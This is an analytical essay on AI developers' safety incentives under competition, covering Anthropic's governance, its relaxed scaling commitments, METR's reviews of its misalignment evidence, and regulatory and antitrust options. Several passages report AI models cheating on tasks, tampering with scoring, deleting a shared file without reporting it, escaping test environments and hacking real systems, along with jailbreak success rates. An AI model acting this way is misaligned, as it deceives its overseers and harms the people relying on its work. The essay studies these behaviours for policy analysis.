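While most critics worry that trustees and nonprofit directors will do too little, Fried and Reiter worry that they may also do too much. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream company in 2000, it agreed to a board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission.

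In July 2021, these directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the firm that sold the ice cream in Israel. Several US states sold their Unilever securities, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022, Unilever gave the Israeli firm what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. The directors had hurt investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman stayed despite his dismissal in 2023 and some of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start competing companies.

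Two cases cannot show that such boards usually backfire. Ben & Jerry's arrangement worked quietly for about two decades before the conflict, and the OpenAI researchers might have left anyway. Still, both boards had a legal right to act but no way to make people they depended on accept the result. Anthropic's trust would face the same difficulty if its directors dismissed a chief executive whom most of the staff supported.

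Fried and Reiter therefore approved of Anthropic's arrangement as they described it in May 2026, under which a large enough majority of stockholders could dissolve the trust. They expected trustees who could lose their positions to avoid extreme decisions, although this would also make them less able to protect the public. The founders' veto, which NPR described in November, removes most of the pressure that outside investors could put on the trustees, who now have more to fear from a united group of founders.

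### What happens when the staff own shares?

Anthropic's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion of its shares when it listed, according to NPR. That is an average of nearly $44 million each. If the total includes the founders, who each have more than $20 billion, the average for everyone else is at most about $17 million.

If a delay lowered the share price by 5%, an employee with $44 million of shares would lose $2.2 million on paper. This matters because employees have power too. They may vote on the trust's special board seat, and they can put pressure on directors by threatening to leave, as OpenAI's staff did. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trust and neutralise its control in a fight over whether to hold back a model.

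Wealth could also make some employees more independent. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, so someone with $44 million of shares could receive $4.4 million before tax. A researcher with that much money can afford to resign in protest, or to accept a lower share price for the sake of safety. According to Amodei, many people joined Anthropic because of its safety practices. How the staff would vote depends on whether those people still value safety as much, and on how many newer employees joined for other reasons.

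### Does it all come down to trusting the founders?

Frazier calls the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the original trustees, which may have preserved the company's mission but raises doubts about the trust's independence. Outsiders cannot easily check how independent the trust is, because its governing agreement is not public.

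Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, has little hope that the trust will be a key part of Anthropic's governance after the listing, because the trustees have no say over day-to-day decisions. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, argues that since the trust and the founders hold the power, people must decide whether to trust them to balance society's interests. Both spoke to The Verge, and *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) reported their comments.

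Chaudhry's objection is strongest for routine releases, which come every few months and leave little time to change the board. The trust should matter more in a long dispute or in choosing the next chief executive. Lipton's point is harder to answer, because the structure can keep investors from forcing the founders to hurry but offers much less protection if the founders themselves want to hurry.

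The company's reply rests largely on its intentions. On the day of the listing, Amodei said that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control, and that it would not bend to business or political pressure. He said the listing had strengthened both its finances and its resolve. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company remained true to its vision and wanted AI developers to compete on safety. The extra money makes it easier for the company to wait, but the promise depends on the people making it, and some former allies no longer believe them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to cause a catastrophe.

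### Permission is not money

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no trust or foundation with power over their boards. Meta is an ordinary company, as are Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Even so, outside shareholders do not have full control over them. Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half of Meta's votes with less than 15% of its shares, and SpaceX gave Musk shares with extra votes before it listed, according to The Information. Zuckerberg could keep his position whether he angered shareholders by holding back a dangerous model or angered the public by releasing it. OpenAI and Anthropic differ in having a stated duty to people outside the company and a body with some power to uphold it.

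Neither addition makes up for the profit a company loses by being cautious. If the $50 million measure also shifted $60 million of profit to a rival, a public benefit corporation could lawfully adopt it but would end up $100 million worse off. Fried and Reiter expect companies without such guardians to rush into the profitable opportunities that others give up, so the public might gain little from restraint at one or two firms. Lipton also thinks the real limit on Anthropic's good intentions will be its need for money. OpenAI's safety committee has the clearest power of any of these bodies to stop a release, but it cannot postpone a payment on a data centre or make a competitor wait.

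## What have developers done when safety cost them something?

A company's charter sets out what its leaders may do for safety, but their past decisions are better evidence of what they will give up for it. Those decisions can be hard to interpret because companies usually have several reasons for holding back a model, only some of which concern other people's safety.

Anthropic finished its first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research instead of releasing it, as the company explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took a market that Anthropic could have entered first. The sacrifice looks enormous today, but at the time nobody knew how many people would want a chatbot, and a young company might have struggled to find the computing power to serve them.

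### What did Anthropic give up in 2026?

The delay in pretraining its next model set Anthropic back at least six weeks in its race with rivals, which Amodei called "very substantial", according to Lotz. The delay did the company much less harm than a shutdown would have, because customers could still use the existing models and the company's other research continued.

Anthropic also had selfish reasons to wait. It needed some of the time to protect the model's weights, which are valuable property. Amodei also presented the company's voluntary steps as showing that it believed in the legislation he was proposing, and a company can lobby more convincingly once it has taken such steps itself. Critics were adding to the pressure. Shortly before the listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and on the day of the listing more than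 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters, as Nolan reported.

Amodei announced the delay 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. The company's market value had by then slipped towards $1 trillion, according to Nolan, so announcing what might have been bad news was risky. But if Anthropic had already disclosed the same delay in October, it made the decision before it had public shareholders, so the episode is weak evidence of what it would do if they objected.

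Moving staff may set Anthropic back more than the delay, because it could last longer. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. That is only about 2% of its employees, but they come from the teams that build its models.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. The pause delayed some launches, so the company gave up sales of models it had already paid to develop. Amodei said in the essay that the classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Fear of another scandal could also explain the pause, because over the summer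 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had escaped from test environments, and some had hacked into real systems.

Pausing a model's public release protects people from misuse by customers, but the developer can still use the model internally to build a more powerful one. Anthropic says it also limited its own use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. As an experiment, it will now wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. If these models are as useful as the company hopes, each wait means two weeks of research without its best research tool.

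Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead "at many points". Mowshowitz (2026) partly agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, where he says the company sometimes does the right thing at a short-term cost and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decision in ways outsiders cannot easily see.

### How much time did the delay buy?

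The six weeks may have slowed the arrival of dangerous AI by only two or three days. That is the median estimate from an AI Futures Project model described in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The slowdown is probably much shorter than six weeks mainly because research continued. When Anthropic does start training, it can use any better methods it has found in the meantime, so it recovers much of the lost time.

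If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait, it would slow progress more, even though it sounds like the smaller sacrifice, because it applies to one model after another and takes a tool away from researchers. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

These figures measure only when dangerous capabilities arrive. Six weeks of work on security could still matter a lot if it prevented a theft, and six weeks on alignment could reveal a serious flaw. But a company can give up much of its lead while the rest of the world gains almost no time. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. If so, the time needed is far longer than any company could delay on its own.

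### What happened to the promise to pause?

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its best-known safety commitment. The policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models became more capable than its safety procedures could handle. Anthropic removed that requirement in February 2026.

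Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, which was too little to prove that the risk was high but enough to stop the company from arguing that it was low.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, a research organisation, judged that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

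Competition appears only indirectly in this list, although the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement reported by Firstpost. The technical reasons would apply even to a developer without rivals, because nobody knew how to build the necessary security. But such a developer could have kept its promise by waiting until somebody did, which is harder for a company with competitors.

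The firmest promises about delay in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now depend on what the company's rivals do. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that coincide with a doubling in the rate of AI progress probably caused by AI itself.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
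|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every rival with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed the rivals' protection, and delay if necessary |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
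| Close rivals have weak safeguards | No specific commitment |

The policy does not list the last case, the one that race models describe. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the policy does not cover. It also argues that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This may be true, but Anthropic gave up its promise because it expected rivals to make keeping it too great a disadvantage, and it acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

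The earlier promises that Anthropic kept were less burdensome. It introduced stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025 and later said it had done so "at reasonable costs". That same month, it narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. In October 2024, it had already lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, and in March 2025 it had dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.

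Anthropic gave a technical reason for each change. For instance, it said that doing assessments every three months left its teams too little time to improve their methods. That is plausible, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company changed a rule because it was badly designed or because it was inconvenient.

Anthropic has also added requirements to publish regular reports on the risk from its models and, in some cases, to have them reviewed externally. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can approve the company's choice of reviewers. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thought that openly dropping a commitment was better than keeping it on paper and breaking it later. The November delay shows that a company can hold back even after removing the rule that would have required it to.

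### Do OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar exceptions?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the level of risk had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

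Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework recommends some safeguards for the whole industry, because they would do little good if only one company used them. It says that Google's own adoption may depend on whether others adopt them too. Anthropic had included a similar exception in an October 2024 footnote, which allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a danger threshold without equivalent ones.

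Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months, which supports the race-to-the-top argument. Companies that copy one another's safeguards may also copy one another's exceptions, though all three may instead have written similar exceptions because they noticed the same problem. The exceptions also reinforce one another, because each company's caution depends partly on the others', and one careless developer could give each of the three a reason to relax its safeguards.

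Some exceptions are harder to use than others. OpenAI must announce that it is relaxing its safeguards, which would invite criticism, whereas Google only has to decide that too few others have adopted a measure. None of this shows that any of the three has weakened a safeguard this way.

OpenAI's 2025 revision also removed persuasion from the list of dangerous capabilities that the framework tracks. The company said it would deal with that risk through its rules for users and restrictions on political campaigning. A rival's behaviour does not obviously explain this change. Removing persuasion leaves OpenAI with fewer tests that could delay a release, though a narrower framework might also help a company concentrate on the worst dangers.

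### Shorter tests and staff who quit

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to examine some new models. Someone who had tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023 said they had six months, and that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. People familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure.

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can shorten a test without making it worse, but it helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to test for, which take people time to find. OpenAI probably did less of this searching when it cut testing from months to days.

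Some employees have resigned because they thought their companies were taking too much risk. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that it was reckless to keep developing advanced AI, and later spoke at the protest on the day of the listing. Anthropic responds to such criticism by saying it has tried to show that AI can be built carefully and still succeed commercially.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

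Resigning from a frontier developer can be expensive, so people who do it are probably sincere, and they know things that outsiders don't. But sincere people can disagree about the same facts, and contented employees rarely make news by staying. Three former Anthropic employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Rapid hiring could have caused that even without competitive pressure.

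### What outside reviewers found

METR, a nonprofit that assesses the dangers of AI systems, has seen more of Anthropic's internal evidence than almost any other outsider. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong aims. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do that much damage.

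They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Safety that depends on limited capability lasts only while models remain limited, and every developer is working to make them more capable. If METR is right, the risk was low in July because of the models' limits rather than Anthropic's spending on safety, so the low risk cannot show that this spending will be enough for stronger models. However, the review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal report, so it is better evidence of weaknesses in Anthropic's argument than of how the company's models would behave.

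METR reached similarly mixed conclusions about the risk that AI could automate and greatly accelerate research. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that this risk was very low. After receiving much more access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

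Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review, but it let METR publish the review without redactions. Letting critics publish findings like these has a downside for a company, especially shortly before a listing. Anthropic was less open in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which Anthropic removed because it could "accelerate other AI developers".

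Both safety and profit could explain that decision, because keeping a useful research method secret slows the race and also preserves Anthropic's lead. Either way, the public can't check METR's reasoning, although METR could still state its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

### Do developers in the same market behave alike?

If competition alone determined safety, developers selling similar products to similar customers should end up with similarly safe models. One test is to compare how often their models engage in reward hacking, which means scoring well without properly doing the task, for example by tampering with the scoring program. An Anthropic study described in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) found that models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

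In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan published results for 20 models, each tested in 25 scenarios with every variant repeated five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, a model had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

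Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and the two news reports give these rates of cheating:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
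| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates. Models with published weights from Nvidia, Z.AI and Moonshot had some of the highest. Such a wide range suggests that market pressure doesn't lead all developers to the same level of safety.

The companies with low rates don't necessarily care more. Google's own models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, a far wider gap than the seven points between its best model and OpenAI's. All of Google's models come from a company with the same owners and charter, so something else must explain most of that difference. Gemini 3.8 Flash is an older-generation model from Google's faster, cheaper line, whose buyers may accept more mistakes. Google may also not have learned how to reduce cheating until later.

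Small differences in score are even less informative. Each score is an average across 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. One scenario could therefore account for the gap between Claude and GPT-6.2 Astra.

The rates also depend on the tasks and the instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. All but one model cheated under the ordinary instructions, and 37% of the apparent successes involved cheating. Strict warnings cut the overall cheating rate from 33% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more after a warning. A low score on Gray Swan's test may therefore not carry over to other work.

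Customers also have reason to avoid an agent that cheats, so a low rate of cheating may reflect commercial demand more than restraint. Gray Swan's tests of protection against chemical weapons are better evidence of restraint, because the victims would be strangers. Single attempts to get around the safeguards succeeded 1.4% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% with Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 25% chance of success with the first model and 69% with the second. Developers in the same market therefore also differ in this protection, even though most of their customers would never notice.

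### What would they have done without rivals?

These comparisons show that developers have some freedom to choose, but they cannot show how much competition reduces safety. Suppose two companies would test a new model for 12 and 9 weeks if they had no rivals, and competition shortens each test by 4 weeks. Outsiders would see tests of 8 and 5 weeks. The difference between the companies is 3 weeks with or without competition, so comparing them cannot reveal the 4 weeks that each test lost.

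In general, if *F* is what a company would do without rivals and *K* is what competition takes away, outsiders can observe only

*S* = *F* − *K*.

A company that tests its models for eight weeks might have tested them for 12 if it had no rivals. It might also have tested them for only six, if competition for customers and staff had made it more careful, which would make *K* negative. Nobody can rerun the past few years with a single AI developer to find out. That developer might also have built its models later, or never raised the money to build them.

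Comparing a company with its own past avoids some of this problem. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for months when it had a clear lead, and some later models for days when rivals were close. Anthropic held back its first Claude model in 2022, then began selling it in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. Both changes are consistent with competition reducing caution. But OpenAI had automated more of its testing by then, and Anthropic said the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, so a release would reveal less about what was possible. Both companies had also become much larger businesses, which might have changed their priorities even without competition.

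Anthropic has nearly revealed its own value of *K*. It waits 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research, but Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. If he thinks each wait is right for its situation, the lack of a common rule shortens Anthropic's wait by 46 to 76 days.

That is only a rough guide, since a developer gives up much less by proposing a law than by obeying one, and Anthropic may lengthen its wait after the trial. The difference also need not come from a desire for profit. A developer that cared only about public safety might choose a shorter wait when acting alone, to keep less careful rivals from moving ahead.

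## Which rules would change the incentives, and who wants them?

The legal wait that Amodei proposes is one of several ways to change developers' incentives. In the earlier inequality, some raise the share of the harm that a developer bears (*s*), some lower the cost of a safety measure (*C*), and some reduce the profit that a careful developer loses to rivals (*D*).

### Making developers pay for harm

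Liability raises *s*, and it is the instrument David Sacks prefers. Sacks was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's science and technology council. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they liked, but to stop asking for an approval process that would supersede product liability (Constantin 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He thinks liability and market pressure already discipline the two companies.

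Amodei would keep liability and add regulation. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says companies should pay for harm "when they fail to exercise reasonable care", even if they obeyed a safety law. This is a negligence standard. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm a defective product causes, however careful the company was. From 9 December 2026, the European Union applies strict liability to standalone software. Its rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses. A court can presume a defect if the technology makes it excessively hard to prove one.

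Negligence can give a developer a stronger incentive to take precautions than strict liability does when the harm is more than the developer could pay. In the worked example, a $50 million measure cuts the chance of a $100 billion accident from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the developer has only $10 billion to lose. Under strict liability, the measure lowers its expected payout from $30 million to $20 million, a saving of $10 million. Under negligence, if a court would treat the measure as reasonable care, a developer that bought it would owe nothing after an accident, so it would save the full $30 million. That is still less than the measure costs, but the developer would buy it under negligence once it had about $17 billion to lose, compared with $50 billion under strict liability. The weakness of negligence is that a court has to decide what reasonable care was, and AI developers themselves disagree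 about that.

Compulsory insurance addresses the problem of the developer's limited wealth by making the developer pay in advance. A fair premium for the whole $100 billion would be $300 million without the measure and $200 million with it, so the developer would save $100 million by spending $50 million. This works only if the insurer can tell that the risk has fallen. Otherwise it will charge the same premium either way, and the incentive disappears. One precedent is American nuclear power, where each operator must carry $500 million of cover and contribute to a shared pool of roughly $16 billion, with a cap on liability beyond that. Neither the EU nor any American state requires anything similar of frontier developers.

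### Tests, inspectors and waiting periods

Requiring every developer to pass the same test before releasing a model lowers *D*, because a careful developer no longer loses customers to one that skipped the testing. It also penalizes developers that are unprepared. If failing the test would cost a company with Anthropic's revenue 5% of one quarter's sales, or $850 million, a measure that made failure ten percentage points less likely would protect $85 million of sales on average.

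If a regulator must approve a model, developers have a reason to prepare for the regulator's tests, which isn't the same as making the model safe. A regulator with poor tests could approve a dangerous model and give everyone false confidence. It could also block a harmless one for political reasons.

No American law requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. The EU's AI Act comes closer. Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents, but they do not need permission to launch. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue. China requires security assessments of public chatbots, largely to control political content.

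Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as its staff. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. They would report incidents, examine the training process as well as the finished model, and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Their main effect would be on trust between rivals, because a developer that could rely on evaluators to catch a cheating competitor would have less reason to cheat first.

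Evaluators risk becoming dependent on the company for access, income or their next job. Sacks has questioned the independence of METR, which Amodei names as a possible evaluator. A legal right of access would help, because a developer could not threaten to withdraw it. For now, the arrangement is voluntary. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and that the White House accord encouraged other companies to take similar steps.

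Requiring developers to wait before using a new model to help build its successor would slow the process in which AI speeds up AI research. Suppose a developer finishes a new frontier model every four months and has to wait 75 days before using it for research. Its researchers would work with the previous model about 60% of the time. Since rivals would face the same rule, waiting would put the developer at less of a disadvantage.

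No country has such a law, and drafting one would be difficult. Amodei's version applies to models "with significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could train a series of slightly better ones and argue that none of them counts. The developer could also give a restricted model work that helps the research but is described as unrelated. Regulators would need to see how a company uses its models internally, so enforcing the wait would probably require embedded evaluators too.

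### Private regulators and public money

A government could also license private firms to do the regulating. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that government set the required outcomes and require AI companies to buy oversight from a licensed regulator. Competition between regulators would encourage better and cheaper methods, lowering *C*. The EU already relies on licensed private bodies to certify medical devices.

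Developers might shop for a lenient regulator, much as banks before the 2008 financial crisis could choose the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. Government is supposed to prevent this by withdrawing licences from regulators with bad results, but results are a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters. If a lax regulator's client has a 0.3% yearly chance of catastrophe and a strict one's has 0.2%, their chances of going ten years without one are 97% and 98%. Officials would have to judge the regulators' methods directly, which requires much of the expertise that private regulation was meant to let them do without.

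Subsidies lower the cost of a safety measure for the developer. In the worked example, a grant of just over $40 million would persuade the developer to adopt a measure worth $100 million to society. But if the measure also shifted $60 million of profit to a rival, the grant would have to exceed $100 million. Subsidies therefore suit research better than delay. They can also pay a company for work it would have done anyway. Grants to outside researchers partly avoid that problem. The British government's AI Security Institute has funded alignment research this way since 2025, starting with £15 million.

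### May rivals agree to slow down?

Developers could set a common limit without waiting for a legislature, but competition (antitrust) law generally forbids rivals to agree on how much they will produce or when they will sell it. Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies have since asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. (A moat, in business, is a barrier that keeps competitors out.) Sacks accused them of wanting to suspend the law "so you can form a cartel".

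Courts may reject the argument that AI developers must agree to slow down because competition makes them careless. The US Supreme Court rejected a very similar argument in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court ruled that rivals cannot defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. Rivals may, however, jointly ask the government for a law imposing a slowdown that they might not be allowed to agree on privately, even if they would profit from it.

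Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) rejected a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would be useful. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Department of Justice tells companies whether it intends to challenge their plan. Customers could still sue. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit nine days after the four companies publicly endorsed a slower pace. The suit alleges that they coordinated to slow development, potentially harming paying subscribers.

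That suit makes Sacks's advice hard to follow. He told the companies that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was to agree not to build it, but in the same message he opposed the protection they would want before agreeing.

The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing antitrust law permits more joint safety work than the debate suggests, through several established routes. Sharing a way to detect deceptive models carries much less legal risk than agreeing on a release date. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks. Senators secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*,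 but it had not become law by December.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubts the sincerity of companies that want both safety rules and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Asking for both can look suspicious because a binding law would make a private agreement unnecessary. But Congress may take years to pass one, and a company that thought the danger was urgent would want an agreement sooner. The scope of the exemption companies request is better evidence of their sincerity. They would not need to discuss prices or customers to limit training runs, and they could accept a government observer and an expiry date.

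### Why would a company ask for rules that bind it?

A careful developer may support a law requiring a safety measure that it wouldn't adopt alone. Suppose its managers value the protection the $50 million measure provides at $70 million, counting both the company's own benefit and their concern for other people. If the measure also shifts $60 million of profit to a rival, adopting it alone leaves them $40 million worse off by their own reckoning. If a law makes the rival adopt it too, that loss of profit disappears and they are $20 million better off.

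A developer that cares only about profit should oppose the law, because the measure costs it $50 million and saves it only $10 million in expected losses. But if compliance would also drive out a start-up that was about to take $80 million of its profit, the law leaves the developer $40 million better off. It will then support the law as firmly as the careful developer does, and its managers may make the same public arguments.

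Sacks calls this regulatory capture, meaning that rules come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. They do so through the fixed cost of compliance. If complying cost $20 million a year, it would take about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its recent rate, but half the revenue of a start-up with $40 million in sales. Sacks says that big laboratories can absorb these costs, "especially when their product is a single model family", but that the costs would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

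Sacks, a venture capitalist, also has a financial interest, because investors in start-ups lose money if rules favour large companies. That doesn't make him wrong, any more than Anthropic's interests make Amodei wrong.

### Applying both readings to Amodei's five principles

Amodei published his five principles for legislation on 30 November 2026. Both readings can explain each principle, as the table shows. The descriptions in the first column follow Stanton (2026), *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

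| Principle | Why a careful developer might want it | How it could protect a large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Rivals can no longer save money by not looking for danger | It already employs people who do this |
| Compulsory testing, with government power to block training or release | A rival cannot win customers with a model that fails | A start-up may run out of money while it waits |
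| Embedded evaluators | They can check that rivals keep to the rules | Anthropic has already accepted the cost |
| A speed limit, possibly a waiting period, to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement | Nobody gains by skipping the wait | Followers lose a quick way to catch up |
| A limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry | A developer can slow down without falling behind | It may fix the present leaders in place |

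Support came quickly, but often for something slightly different. VandeHei and Allen report that on the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans, and for developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a proposal by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said there was "no path forward without regulation". None of these statements commits their companies to a 60- to 90-day wait.

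Amodei wrote in his September essay that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This fits both readings, because a careful company needs that assurance before it can slow down, and a company hoping to protect its position would want it too.

An industry trying to shield itself usually wants one weak national law that overrides stronger state laws, and immunity for companies that obey it. Amodei asks for neither, which is the clearest evidence against the charge of capture. He says a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits. He prefers negligence to strict liability, which is more convenient for Anthropic, though negligence is also the usual standard in American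 law.

Some of his requests beyond the five principles would help Anthropic commercially. He wants tighter controls on chips going to China and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. His plan arguably needs to keep Chinese developers from catching up while American ones slow down, and these measures could do that. They would also weaken some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors.

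### Where should the line fall?

The most specific dispute is over which models the rules would cover. In October, Sacks said that a bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress, and that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He objected to the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Leading models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times more, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

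A rough calculation supports him. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its capacity performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Reaching 10²⁵ operations therefore takes about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost $14 million at $2 an hour. Plenty of start-ups can raise that. If the price of computing halved every two years, the same run would cost $3.5 million in four years, and the rule would cover many more start-ups.

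The low threshold could have been chosen in good faith, since the EU's AI Act uses the same number. But California's frontier AI law, SB 53, spares small companies from its strictest duties, which apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A federal bill could borrow that revenue test, perhaps while still covering small companies whose models show dangerous capabilities. Covering them matters because, as VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates have long warned about smaller models that anyone can download and modify.

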